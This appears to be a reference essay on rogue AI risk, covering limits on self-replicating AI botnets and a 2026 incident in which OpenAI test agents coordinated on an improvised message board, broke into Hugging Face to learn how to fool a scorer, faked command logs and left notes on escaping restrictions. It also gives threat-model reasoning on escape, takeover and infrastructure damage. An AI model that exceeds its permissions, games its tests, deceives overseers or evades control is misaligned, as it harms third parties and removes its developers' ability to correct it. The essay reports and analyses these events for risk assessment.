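### Chips, traffic, money and age

An AI needs enough computing power to run a model, whereas an ordinary botnet needs very little from each device. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Hürriyet Daily News that the scenario is "completely unrealistic" because today's smart models need massive data centres and few computers in the world can host them. He said he would find the fears more realistic if there were evidence that such a model could replicate itself on other systems.

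Thickstun is right about the most capable models. But by the time he spoke, a 27-billion-parameter model in Palisade's experiment had copied itself from server to server, though the servers were easy to break into. So the strength of his objection depends on how much harm a fairly small model can do.

Hijacking huge numbers of weak devices does little to solve the problem. Anthropic estimates that two million TV boxes equal about 40 H100 chips, so a botnet of 10 million would equal about 200. Divided into groups of 15, those boxes could run more than 600,000 copies of a mid-sized model, but each copy would generate text very slowly. That might be fast enough for email fraud, but it would be a serious handicap against defenders who can change a password in a minute.

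Slow network connections would also limit escaped copies. The model that Palisade's agents installed takes up about 119 gigabytes, and sending it over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second would take about 13 hours. Copies could instead download the weights from a public website, but the website's owners might notice the demand. A model spread over several devices also has to pass data between them for every token, and connections between homes are usually slower than those inside one building.

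Copies that rented proper hardware would have to earn enough to pay for it. If one copy needed hardware costing $10 an hour, an invented figure, it would have to earn about $88,000 a year to stay online, which a successful fraudster might manage. A thousand copies would need $88 million a year, and a million would need $88 billion. Their total income would have to grow as fast as their numbers, even as they competed with one another for the same customers or victims. A small population could probably support itself long before a very large one could.

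Escaped copies would also become outdated. They would keep the abilities they left with, and could hardly train a better model on hijacked devices such as televisions. Meanwhile, developers would keep releasing new models, which defenders could use. The copies could keep pace with open-weight models by replacing themselves with each newer one, but they would still lag behind the best commercial models. The original AI would not survive this replacement, so if it had aims of its own, it would have to be sure that its replacement shared them.

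Clark suggests that people may need to release AI agents onto the internet to fight hostile ones, as white blood cells fight infection. But the body recognises its own immune cells and lets them go where they are needed, while a defensive agent would have no right to enter a stranger's computer. Defensive agents that copied themselves might also go wrong. AI that finds and repairs flaws with the owner's permission avoids both problems, but it doesn't reach the cheap devices that nobody maintains. Zhou and Freeman want people to make it harder for replicators to spread through systems, and to prepare for a world where replicators are "here to stay".

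### Spreading without the weights

Some agents could avoid most of these limits by never copying a model. An agent often differs from others only in a few text files, which hold its instructions and its memory of past work. The model runs on a commercial developer's computers, and the agent pays to use it. The agent's scaffolding may be free software that anyone can download.

To reproduce, such an agent would rent or break into an ordinary server, install the public software, copy its text files there and open an account with an AI company. It would need no GPU and would send very little data. Each copy could use the best model on sale and switch when a better one came out. Participants in online debates about AI risk have argued that this kind of replication could happen sooner than the kind that copies model weights, because the agent does not have to steal or run a large model.

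These agents could also evolve more easily, because each copy could edit its own instructions. It could work out which instructions had helped it earn money or avoid notice, and pass those on.

In this reference's terms, an agent of this kind may be rogue but has not escaped, because the developer still holds the weights and can refuse to serve it. In the growth model, that would remove a large part of the population in an afternoon, if the developer could tell which accounts to close. The developer might look for accounts that run day and night with no sign of a person, and cloud companies might look for customers who keep opening new servers with throwaway email addresses. But many legitimate automated businesses would look much the same.

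Agents could also switch to another company's model or to an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, reports that Anthropic has seen several human attackers turn to open models after Claude's safeguards hindered them. An agent that switched to an open model would again have to find its own computing power, and would probably have to use a weaker model.

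### Amodei's forecast

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a much more alarming assessment in response to a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a hacking test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, as misaligned as that one, could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects it to grow further if AI becomes more powerful without safeguards.

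Amodei claims that such a swarm could do this between about March and September 2027. He does not say that a takeover is likely, and he argues that developers should slow down to prevent one.

Many security experts doubted even this. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, Vishal Misra of Columbia University said that the internet consists of many networks, which use routers from different manufacturers and run different operating systems. It has no central switch, and its designers built it to survive the loss of any part. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that taking over all of it would be nearly impossible and very expensive, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of Expel, another security company, called the malicious swarm "far-fetched". Sabin adds that the agents in July were in a test for which OpenAI had turned off their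 safety classifiers, the programs that block dangerous requests.

Misra's point applies well to an ordinary worm but less well to an AI that can devise a new attack for each machine, as the Toronto worm did. However, that worm's test network had only 33 machines, far fewer than the billions on the internet.

The objection about the cost of computing power is harder to answer. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, told Sabin that a traditional botnet costs little to run, while an AI swarm needs models and hardware. If the swarm uses commercial models, their owners can monitor it and cut it off. If it uses open models, somebody has to pay for the computers. He called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". Hijacked hardware would reduce this constraint, but most easily hijacked devices have little computing power.

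Anthropic's replication study in October was partly an attempt to answer such objections. According to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026), the company suggested that a botnet of household devices might break into data centres and use their chips to grow faster. Amodei's forecast depends most on this step. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself expects the first replicators to spread slowly and to rely on poorly secured devices. Such replicators could persist for years without coming close to holding the internet, which would require capturing many well-guarded data centres and keeping them after their owners noticed.

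The evidence therefore gives little reason to expect a takeover of the whole internet by September 2027. A smaller AI-run botnet that is hard to remove is quite plausible in that period, especially if a person releases it.

### Damage without taking everything

Agents could cause large losses without controlling the whole internet. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that they could do billions of dollars of damage today by compromising a few widely used software providers. Many businesses buy the same software, even though the internet's networks are diverse, as Misra says. In 2024 a faulty update from one cybersecurity firm, with no attacker involved, grounded flights and disrupted banks and hospitals around the world.

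Ordinary botnets already do harm by sending so much traffic to a website that nobody else can use it. Jacobs reports an attack in 2025 that reached 11.5 trillion bits per second, enough to fill more than 50,000 home connections, though it lasted only seconds. An AI could make such attacks more persistent by finding a new way in after defenders had closed the old one, but it would add little to their volume, which depends on the devices and their connections. It could also steal money or passwords. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested to CBS News that an AI could get hold of an authorised user's login details and order a power station to shut down.

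Organisations with little money for security would be the most exposed. Hürriyet Daily News reports that schools, hospitals and water treatment systems can take years to patch their software and build defences. The number of deaths would depend on how long essential services stayed off, but Amodei's figure of hundreds of billions of dollars measures only financial damage. Damage on that scale would be at least a hundred times the property threshold in California's law, but it wouldn't necessarily involve anywhere near ten million deaths.

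People might also struggle to tell whether AI was responsible. In November 2026, disruptions affected Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026), the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, repeated an acquaintance's suggestion that superintelligence might be the cause, although he was 98 per cent certain that the incidents were not cyberattacks. Investigations pointed to a router installation at the FAA, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase and a capacity problem at Microsoft. Officials and the companies reported no evidence of malicious AI. Similar confusion could help a real replicator spread, because engineers might spend the first days looking for an ordinary fault.

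An AI that was trying to persist would have reason to limit the damage it did. Taking down the internet would cut its copies off from one another, and taking down the power grid would shut many of them off. Theft and blackmail would serve that goal better than destruction. A person who released an AI to cause destruction would not have this reason to hold back.

### What would survival online add?

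METR ranked rogue replication below other threats, and Anthropic and OpenAI now give it less weight than they did. There is still a good case for making it a lower priority. A misaligned AI inside a large developer has access to far more computing power than an escaped copy could easily obtain, and the July attack began inside OpenAI's own test. Criminals can also use AI to break into computers or commit fraud, whether or not it can survive on its own.

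Any reassurance based on AI's lack of ability looks weaker after the experiments of 2026. Even slow, fairly weak copies could matter, because people could no longer end the problem by asking one company to switch off one system. They would have to find every copy or accept that some would remain.

Time could be the most valuable thing an escaped AI gained. The AI could use it to earn money, recruit people or wait for better open-weight models. It might also wait for companies to build the robots and automated factories that it could not build itself.

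Until then, even a million copies would depend on people for everything physical. Copies in television boxes would run on electricity that households pay for, and copies in data centres would need technicians and replacement chips.

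## What harm have AI agents done while acting without permission?

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's computers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had asked them to attack it. They took login details, code and private data. The agents apparently did not replicate by copying their own weights elsewhere, and they depended throughout on computers that OpenAI could have switched off.

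### An impossible test

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, and the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, with no direct internet access. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking so that it could measure the most they could do.

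Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that each agent was instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail.

Many of the tasks could not be done that way. ExploitGym's creators say this was true of 30 to 40 per cent of them. OpenAI found that none of its models had produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. Its figure may be lower because its version of the test checked only the flag, so an agent could pass an "impossible" task another way. The agents rarely gave up, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed with one another were among those 198.

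OpenAI had not meant the agents to communicate, but their sandboxes all fetched software from a shared internal service, and on 8 July agents that were stuck began leaving requests for help there. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

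OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part in the attack. But of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90 per cent joined in.

### Why Hugging Face?

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed that another AI would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped that Hugging Face held records of earlier tests that would show how this judge worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI had not installed a judge, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first night and received full marks.

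OpenAI's technical report gives more weight to a simpler motive, that the agents were looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents cared more about the scoring, since many were already confident that their task had no solution. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scoring system, 89 as interested in solutions or earlier attempts, and only 21 as wanting to help other agents. These numbers are rough because the investigators had no time to check them carefully.

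Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

### What the agents reached

On 10 July an agent found login details for 14 Hugging Face accounts exposed in a public dataset. The next day agents used these and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to get into the servers that process its users' data, and ran their own commands on 41 of them. In under 13 hours they went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

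The agents downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. They also collected passwords and keys for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging system. Dubach counts 17,613 separate actions by adding up the daily totals in Hugging Face's report.

In an update quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI said the agents had used exposed login details to enter four accounts on four other services. The agents stored data in one account and relayed traffic through another.

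The lasting damage seems to have been limited. OpenAI says its own customers were unaffected. One agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's private source code, but the change never reached the live product. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while it worked out what it could do. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

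### Eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI had earlier chances to stop this. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the shared software service to communicate. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

On 4 July, the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. Investigators found that agents had gained administrator control, so OpenAI rebuilt the service, and this also wiped the message board. The people leading the response did not realise how important the board was. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet with a new board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as both missing warnings and failing to act on them.

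Hugging Face reacted faster than OpenAI. It locked the agents out on 13 July, two days after they reached its servers, and announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attacker had taken any OpenAI data. A further alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own agents, and on 20 July it found that they held stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. This was nine days after the break-in and about eight weeks after the first sightings in May.

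The table sets out four episodes from OpenAI's reports. None of them includes an agent copying a model's weights.

| Date (2026) | What people had asked for | What the agents did | What they copied or shared | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Ordinary training tasks, some needing files the agents could not reach | Used strangers' Hugging Face logins and set up a relay to the internet | Notes and requests for files | A team noticed in late May, but the activity continued |
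| 26 June to 5 July | ExploitGym tasks | Took control of OpenAI's software service, which later crashed | Credentials and hacking methods | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
| 8 to 13 July | ExploitGym tasks | Broke into Hugging Face and used accounts on other services | Credentials, four code repositories, some private data | Hugging Face locked them out |
| 13 to 19 July | Hacking tests | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | Keys to OpenAI's cloud systems | An alert led OpenAI to shut the models down |

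Switching off the research model also took time. OpenAI needed ten days, even though it owned the computers and knew which model it was looking for. It began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July and blocked the test altogether the next day. By 23 July staff believed they had shut down everything that used this family of models, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model. But on 29 July staff found one more version and shut it down.

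At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped running at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an unrelated process probably killed them. Activity on the board fell sharply afterwards. An AI that runs on somebody else's hardware can lose most of its agents without anyone intending it. OpenAI could not have stopped the attack deliberately, because it did not know about it.

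### Misbehaving or escaped?

The policy analyst Samuel Hammond distinguishes an AI that merely misbehaves from a "rogue AI", which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* reports his distinction and classes this case as misbehaviour. This reference uses "rogue" more broadly than Hammond does, so the agents count as rogue here. They don't count as escaped, because their weights were still on OpenAI's computers.

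The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) makes the same point about the weights, although it describes the agents as having "gone rogue". The agents reached the public internet, but somebody could still have found the machines that held their weights and switched them off.

The essay *…but have the weights left the server?* objects that nobody has made OpenAI prove that the model's weights stayed on its servers. It considers a hidden copy unlikely, but argues that independent experts should be able to examine the logs after every such incident. This is sensible, since OpenAI had overlooked a great deal and the agents eventually controlled one of its research clusters. Still, OpenAI's long list of what the agents took does not include weights, and a copy of the model on another computer would have done little to help them pass their test.

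The agents left a short program running at Hugging Face that checked for new commands every five seconds and sent back the results. The model that wrote the commands stayed at OpenAI, so the agents could do harm at a distance without solving any of the problems that escaped copies face, such as finding enough computing power. This arrangement also let either company end the attack, Hugging Face by locking the agents out or OpenAI by shutting them down.

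On 19 July, agents using a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's systems, and used them to regain administrator control. Reuters, as quoted by Astral Codex Ten, reported that one agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's restrictions. Switching off a model therefore may not be enough if the next one can continue its work.

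It is less clear whether the agents were trying to evade human control, which is the other half of Hammond's definition. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The cases they found were small experiments, and the agents said they were trying to deceive the automated scorer. OpenAI likewise found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. But the agent that proposed a change to Hugging Face's code gave it a harmless-sounding, inaccurate description that could have misled any employee who read it.

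### Agents that gave up their own runs

The argument that AI will spare the people it depends on assumes that AI will try to keep itself running. Several of these agents agreed to risk or end their own runs so that others could learn how the scoring worked. A coordinator told one agent to go ahead with an experiment only if it accepted "permadeath", and it did. Another agent hesitated to give up its remaining computing budget, but apparently agreed after a fellow agent argued that the result would "save hundreds".

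These agents cared more about the test, and about other agents' chances of passing it, than about staying switched on. An AI with these priorities would have less reason to protect the technicians who keep it running than the dependence argument supposes. However, the agents had little to lose, since many believed they had already spoiled their chance of passing, and ending one run does not delete the model. Their choices therefore do not show that a model would accept its own permanent destruction.

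### How much does a hacking test prove?

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, regards the incident as a turning point and calls it the first cyberattack that AI conceived, designed and executed (Toner, 2026). In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra, one of the three investigators, calls it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". On this view, AI has already done harm without permission while still nowhere near physical independence.

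Others think that people are making too much of the incident. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the legal scholar Kate Klonick (2026) rejects the idea that the lesson is about AI going rogue and argues that self-serving hype is steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. AI companies do gain from making their products sound powerful, but that doesn't easily explain why OpenAI delayed its most advanced training runs because of the incident. METR took no payment for the investigation, apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and its investigators confirmed much of what the agents did from the original records. Their independence was limited, however, because OpenAI chose the dates they could study and could remove non-public information from their report.

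A more specific objection is that the conditions were artificial. The agents were taking a hacking test, so hacking was an obvious thing to try, and OpenAI had removed safeguards that its customers' agents would have had. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its normal instructions and software made agents over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test. An automatic reviewer it offers customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI also says its new monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

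These results make a repeat by an ordinary customer's agent much less likely, if they hold up outside OpenAI's own preliminary tests. They are less reassuring about AI companies' internal tests, because the companies will keep running their most capable models without safeguards to find out what they can do. Even a hundredfold reduction, applied evenly, would leave about 7 of the 700 attackers, and a single agent found both the exposed Hugging Face logins and the first way into Hugging Face's servers. People who run open-weight models can leave the safeguards out, and OpenAI expects such models to reach similar abilities soon.

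The hacking test also cannot explain what happened in May. One agent was filling in a spreadsheet that referred to files on the internet. When it could not open them, it tried to break into OpenAI's software service to get online. Other agents were looking for a missing file of protein data, and one of them used a stranger's exposed login to search Hugging Face for it. In another training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time but had no button for this. It took full control of the computer and changed the time that way, and OpenAI's training rewarded it for succeeding. The company found that such probing became more common as training went on, so the July agents were probably repeating habits learned on office work.

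The agents were pursuing an assigned task, but they used methods their instructions had ruled out. Astral Codex Ten points out that theorists of misalignment always expected it to involve an AI pursuing the goal it was given in ways nobody wanted.

More than one company has had this problem. Astral Codex Ten describes a test a few months earlier in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos found an answer key on a badly configured machine. Anthropic was using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and it showed Mythos working out how to cover its tracks. In another case, Mythos broke through to the open internet and, without being asked, posted details of how it had done so on obscure public websites. Wijk and colleagues add that other companies' agents have also set up unauthorised message boards.

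None of this proves that safety training fails. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research suspected that OpenAI had not given some of the models any such training, and warned people worried about misalignment not to claim too much before more was known. Wijk and colleagues later established that the research model had not been built to obey every request or to misbehave for an experiment. OpenAI redacted part of their account of the model's training, so Shlegeris's suspicion remains partly unresolved.

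The best reason for restraint in judging the incident is that the damage was limited. The agents stole data and passwords, which falls below the lowest level of the scale used in this reference, a single death. They also carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which are on California's list of dangerous conduct. But the law also requires 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests anything close to either.

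Astral Codex Ten replies that the first sign of a danger is often mild, like the light rain at the edge of a hurricane. The comparison assumes that worse is coming, which is the point in dispute. But the reply does identify a weakness in the reassurance, since the damage was small largely because of what the agents were looking for. They wanted information about a test, and they had enough access to do Hugging Face much more harm if that had helped them get it. They chose the company because they thought it had useful files. An agent that expected to find such files on a hospital's network might have gone there instead, and even a cautious intruder can crash a system by accident, as these agents had already done at OpenAI.

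## Could AI cause mass deaths by disabling the systems people depend on?

OpenAI's agents took files from Hugging Face, but an intruder with the same access to a hospital or a water company could stop machines that keep people alive. The number of deaths would depend mostly on how long the machines stayed off and whether people had another way to do what the machines did. Even if an AI avoided such attacks to keep itself running, terrorists or hostile states could still use AI to carry them out, and a bug in AI-written code could still shut the machines down.

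### From a failed computer to a death

The table gives rough limits for four systems.

| System | What has to fail | What people can fall back on | Time before deaths rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Patient records, test results or drug orders | Paper records, other hospitals | Minutes for some emergency patients, one to three days for a whole hospital |
| Electricity | Supply to a large area | Batteries, generators | Hours for people on medical devices at home, days in severe heat or cold |
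| Water | Pumping or treatment | Storage tanks, bottled water, running the plant by hand | About three days with nothing to drink |
| Food | Harvesting, processing, cold storage or transport | Shop stocks, grain reserves | Weeks for most adults with nothing to eat |

Hospitals have the least time to restore their systems before patients die. Ransomware encrypts an organisation's files until the organisation pays. SC Media's *Why ransomware is so dangerous for healthcare* explains that doctors then lose access to patients' histories, medication lists and allergy warnings, and have to use paper procedures designed for hours, not weeks. A patient may die because a test result arrives too late or because nobody knows about an allergy.

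Black Book Research, a market research firm, asked 284 people who buy cybersecurity for European hospitals how long their hospital could work safely without its electronic records. According to ITPro's *Hospital cyber attacks are increasingly hitting patient care*, 59 per cent were confident of managing 24 hours, 32 per cent 48 hours and 14 per cent 72 hours. The survey measured confidence rather than harm, and only a quarter of the hospitals had rehearsed a full shutdown in the previous year.

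A hospital hit by a cyberattack can send patients elsewhere. DysruptionHub's *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska* (2026) reports that a hospital in Falls City, Nebraska, diverted its critical patients after an attack in October 2026 but kept its emergency room open. Diversion works only while neighbouring hospitals are running, so an attack that disabled every hospital in a region would leave patients with nowhere to go.

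A power failure can spread to other systems because water pumps, telephone networks and cold stores all need electricity. Hospital generators usually have fuel for a few days, but the pumps that supply more fuel also need electricity. Backups that could cover any one of these failures would start to run out at the same time.

In July 2026, attackers struck the control systems of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026) reports that the plant in Braham stopped and the city asked people to use less water. The plant was offline for nearly two hours, according to WaterWorld's *Multiple Minnesota water utilities investigate coordinated cyberattack*. Some of the affected communities had limited stored water, but a single town can bring in bottled water before anyone dies of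 thirst.

Unsafe water could be more dangerous than no water, because people would go on drinking it. The Hacker News also reports that US agencies had just warned of a separate Iran-linked campaign in which attackers changed the readings shown to operators of industrial equipment and disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns. Operators who trusted their screens might learn of a problem only when people fell ill.

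Attackers have also interfered with food storage. On 11 and 12 October 2026 they heated refrigeration units in about 700 French shops, some to 50°C, according to The National Wales' *Hackers hijack supermarket fridges across Europe*. A second wave of attacks hit at least nine countries in early November. Cybernews' *Who's behind the wave of refrigerator hacks that hit Europe* reports that the attack on one Stockholm shop came at about 2 a.m. and had ruined the stock by the time staff noticed hours later.

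The attacks did little damage to the food supply. TechCentral.ie's *European authorities probe ongoing attacks targeting grocery refrigerators* reports that the Swedish chain ICA had problems at 23 shops, eight of which threw food away, and that the Finnish chain Kesko had problems at a handful of its 1,100 shops. Customers could shop elsewhere. Medical supplies are harder to replace. DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026) reports that someone also tampered with cold storage linked to three sites of the French national blood service, and the head of France's cybersecurity agency has warned that healthcare providers keep vaccines in the same kind of equipment.

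### When the harvesters stop

On his blog Noahpinion, Noah Smith describes a far larger failure of the food supply. Nearly every tractor, harvester and food-processing machine in rich countries already runs on software, and he expects AI to write all of that software fairly soon, which would leave people out of practice at programming. If an AI wiped the software or sent out a malicious update, the machines would stop, and Smith thinks the whole human population would begin to starve within a few weeks. He writes that in ten years there may not be enough human programmers to get the machines working again.

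Smith's evidence for the loss of skill is a randomised trial by Anthropic in which software developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming tool. Those who had AI assistance scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz about concepts they had used minutes earlier. The trial shows that people can learn less when AI helps them, but it did not test whether experienced programmers forget what they already know, which matters more for his scenario.

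His timeline is also too short for most of the world. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization puts the world's cereal stocks at around 30 per cent of a year's use, or between three and four months' supply. Farms of under two hectares, many of which use little machinery, grow roughly a third of the world's food. But the stocks are unevenly spread, and the machines needed to mill and transport the grain might also have stopped. A failure in harvest season would do much more damage than one in winter.

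Smith considers starvation a lesser threat than engineered disease. He argues that no AI company has a monopoly, so if the AI that maintains the harvesters turned hostile, people could probably use another company's AI to fix them. He acknowledges that this would fail if all the AIs colluded or if the hostile AI locked people out of the harvesters.

A rival AI could find the fault and write replacement software far faster than a human team. But manufacturers often design machines to accept only software they have approved, so the rival would need the manufacturer's cooperation and digital keys. If the attack had also disabled remote updates, someone would have to visit each machine. When a faulty cybersecurity update grounded flights in 2024, a fix was known within hours, but technicians spent days applying it to computers by hand.

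Collusion is harder to assess. In July, agents running on two OpenAI models worked together against Hugging Face, so cooperation between models is possible. But those agents came from the same company and were taking the same test. There is much less reason to expect a competitor's AI, working for a farmer, to join a plot to starve people.

Smith's reason for optimism is therefore convincing for a software failure in one industry. It is weaker if the attack physically destroys equipment, because AI cannot repair a burnt-out transformer by rewriting code. It is weaker still if the electricity and telephone networks that repairers need are also down.

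### How many people have such failures killed?

The best estimate of deaths from ransomware attacks comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023), a study of American hospitals based on records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. About 3 in 100 Medicare patients in hospital normally die there. Among those already in hospital when an attack began, the figure rose to about 4 in 100. *Hacked to Pieces?* estimates that attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. The full toll was probably higher, since this estimate leaves out younger patients and people whose ambulance had to go further.

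It is much harder to connect an attack to a particular death. In 2020 a woman in Germany died after ransomware forced a Düsseldorf hospital to send her ambulance to another city, which delayed her treatment by about an hour. Prosecutors investigated the hackers for negligent homicide but could not show that she would have lived without the delay. In 2025 a London hospital trust did link a patient's death to the previous year's ransomware attack on Synnovis, a blood-testing company. The trust described the long wait for a test result as one of several contributing factors.

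Most people who die when these systems fail were already ill, and their death certificates list the illness rather than the failure. Researchers therefore compare the number of deaths with the number they would normally expect. This can reveal extra deaths, but not which patients would otherwise have survived.

Estimates of deaths linked to major power failures can differ widely. Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated in *Lights Out* that the blackout of August 2003 caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City. After the Texas power failures of February 2021, the state counted 246 deaths from the winter storm, most of them from cold, while BuzzFeed News estimated about 700 by analyzing extra deaths. Hurricane Maria cut off electricity across Puerto Rico in 2017, in some places for many months. The official count was 64 deaths until researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975.

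| Event | Estimated deaths | How many times larger ten million is |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware in US hospitals, 2016 to 2021 (Medicare patients only) | 42 to 67 | 150,000 to 240,000 |
| New York City blackout, 2003 | 90 | 110,000 |
| Texas storm and power failures, 2021 | 246 to 700 | 14,000 to 41,000 |
| Hurricane Maria and its aftermath, 2017 to 2018 | 2,975 | 3,400 |

The storms themselves caused some of the deaths in Texas and Puerto Rico, so even these figures overstate what the loss of power did.

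About 0.09 per cent of Puerto Rico's roughly 3.3 million people died because of the hurricane and its aftermath. If the same share of the world's eight billion people died, the toll would be about 7 million, which is below this reference's threshold for a catastrophe. Ten million deaths in the United States alone would require a death rate more than 30 times Puerto Rico's.

But Puerto Rico received food, fuel and engineers from places that still had power. If a whole continent lost electricity for months, there would be far less help, and the death rate could be many times higher. No modern society has been through this, so past failures can't rule it out. They do suggest that to kill ten million people, a failure would have to cover much of a continent or more and last for weeks or months, despite everyone's efforts to end it.

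### What has AI attacked so far?

AI systems have taken over more of the work of hacking within about a year. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign that used Claude against about 30 organisations, and attributed it to Chinese state hackers. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people approved the key steps (Help Net Security, *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack*, 2025). Only a few of the attempted intrusions succeeded.

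AISI, the British institute behind RepliBench, measured this kind of ability on two simulated networks in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026). One network imitates a company's office computers. An attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 14 hours. With the same computing budget, GPT-4o (2024) completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. The best single attempt, with a larger budget, reached step 22.

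The other network imitates the control system of an industrial plant, and an attack on it takes seven steps. The newest models in the study completed fewer than one and a half steps on average and never more than three. In these tests, from early 2026, AI was much worse at attacking industrial control systems than office networks. Neither network had defenders, so the models would do worse in practice. But AI companies have released much stronger models since February, so the scores are a minimum for what AI can do now.

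In November 2026 Google reported finding an attack system called exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left exposed (Help Net Security, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, 2026). The system used several language models to study security fixes for popular web applications, work out which flaw each fix repaired, and attack sites that had not installed the fix. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. A person had built and started the system, but it then needed no human direction or approval at any step.

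It is unclear how much harm exploit_agent did. The server also held data stolen from victims, but NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google did not say how many victims there were or show that one of the system's own attacks had obtained the data. But in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, a Google analyst said the system had been used to gain unauthorised access to organisations. Exploit_agent targeted websites, not the control systems of power stations or water plants, and it exploited flaws that already had fixes.

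Other tools have come closer to essential services. The FBI warned in November that criminals had been using one called ARTEX since August against organisations in sectors including healthcare and energy. In some cases they gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target, according to the FBI bulletin, quoted in Sunnucks's *Tech outages spark fears about cyber attacks, machine learning malware*. But privileged access to an energy company's office computers does not necessarily let an intruder switch off its turbines, which usually run on separate systems.

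People appear to have carried out the 2026 attacks on physical equipment. France blames the October freezer attacks on an Iranian state unit called Shahid Kaveh. The Irish Times' *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe's freezer hacks* (2026) also links the unit to attacks on American industrial devices in 2024. Iran denies responsibility for the freezer attacks. Officials have not said who attacked Minnesota's water. No public evidence shows that AI directed either campaign.

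These attacks are still relevant to the risk from AI because they were not very difficult. The head of the French agency said the intruders had exploited basic security failures. Cybernews reports that the security company Forescout found nearly 13,000 vulnerable refrigeration systems in 99 countries. To attack such equipment, an AI would only need to repeat simple attacks in more places than a human team could manage, without being more skilled than the best human hackers. Large power stations are much better protected, and damaging one permanently takes detailed knowledge of that plant.

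### The November outages

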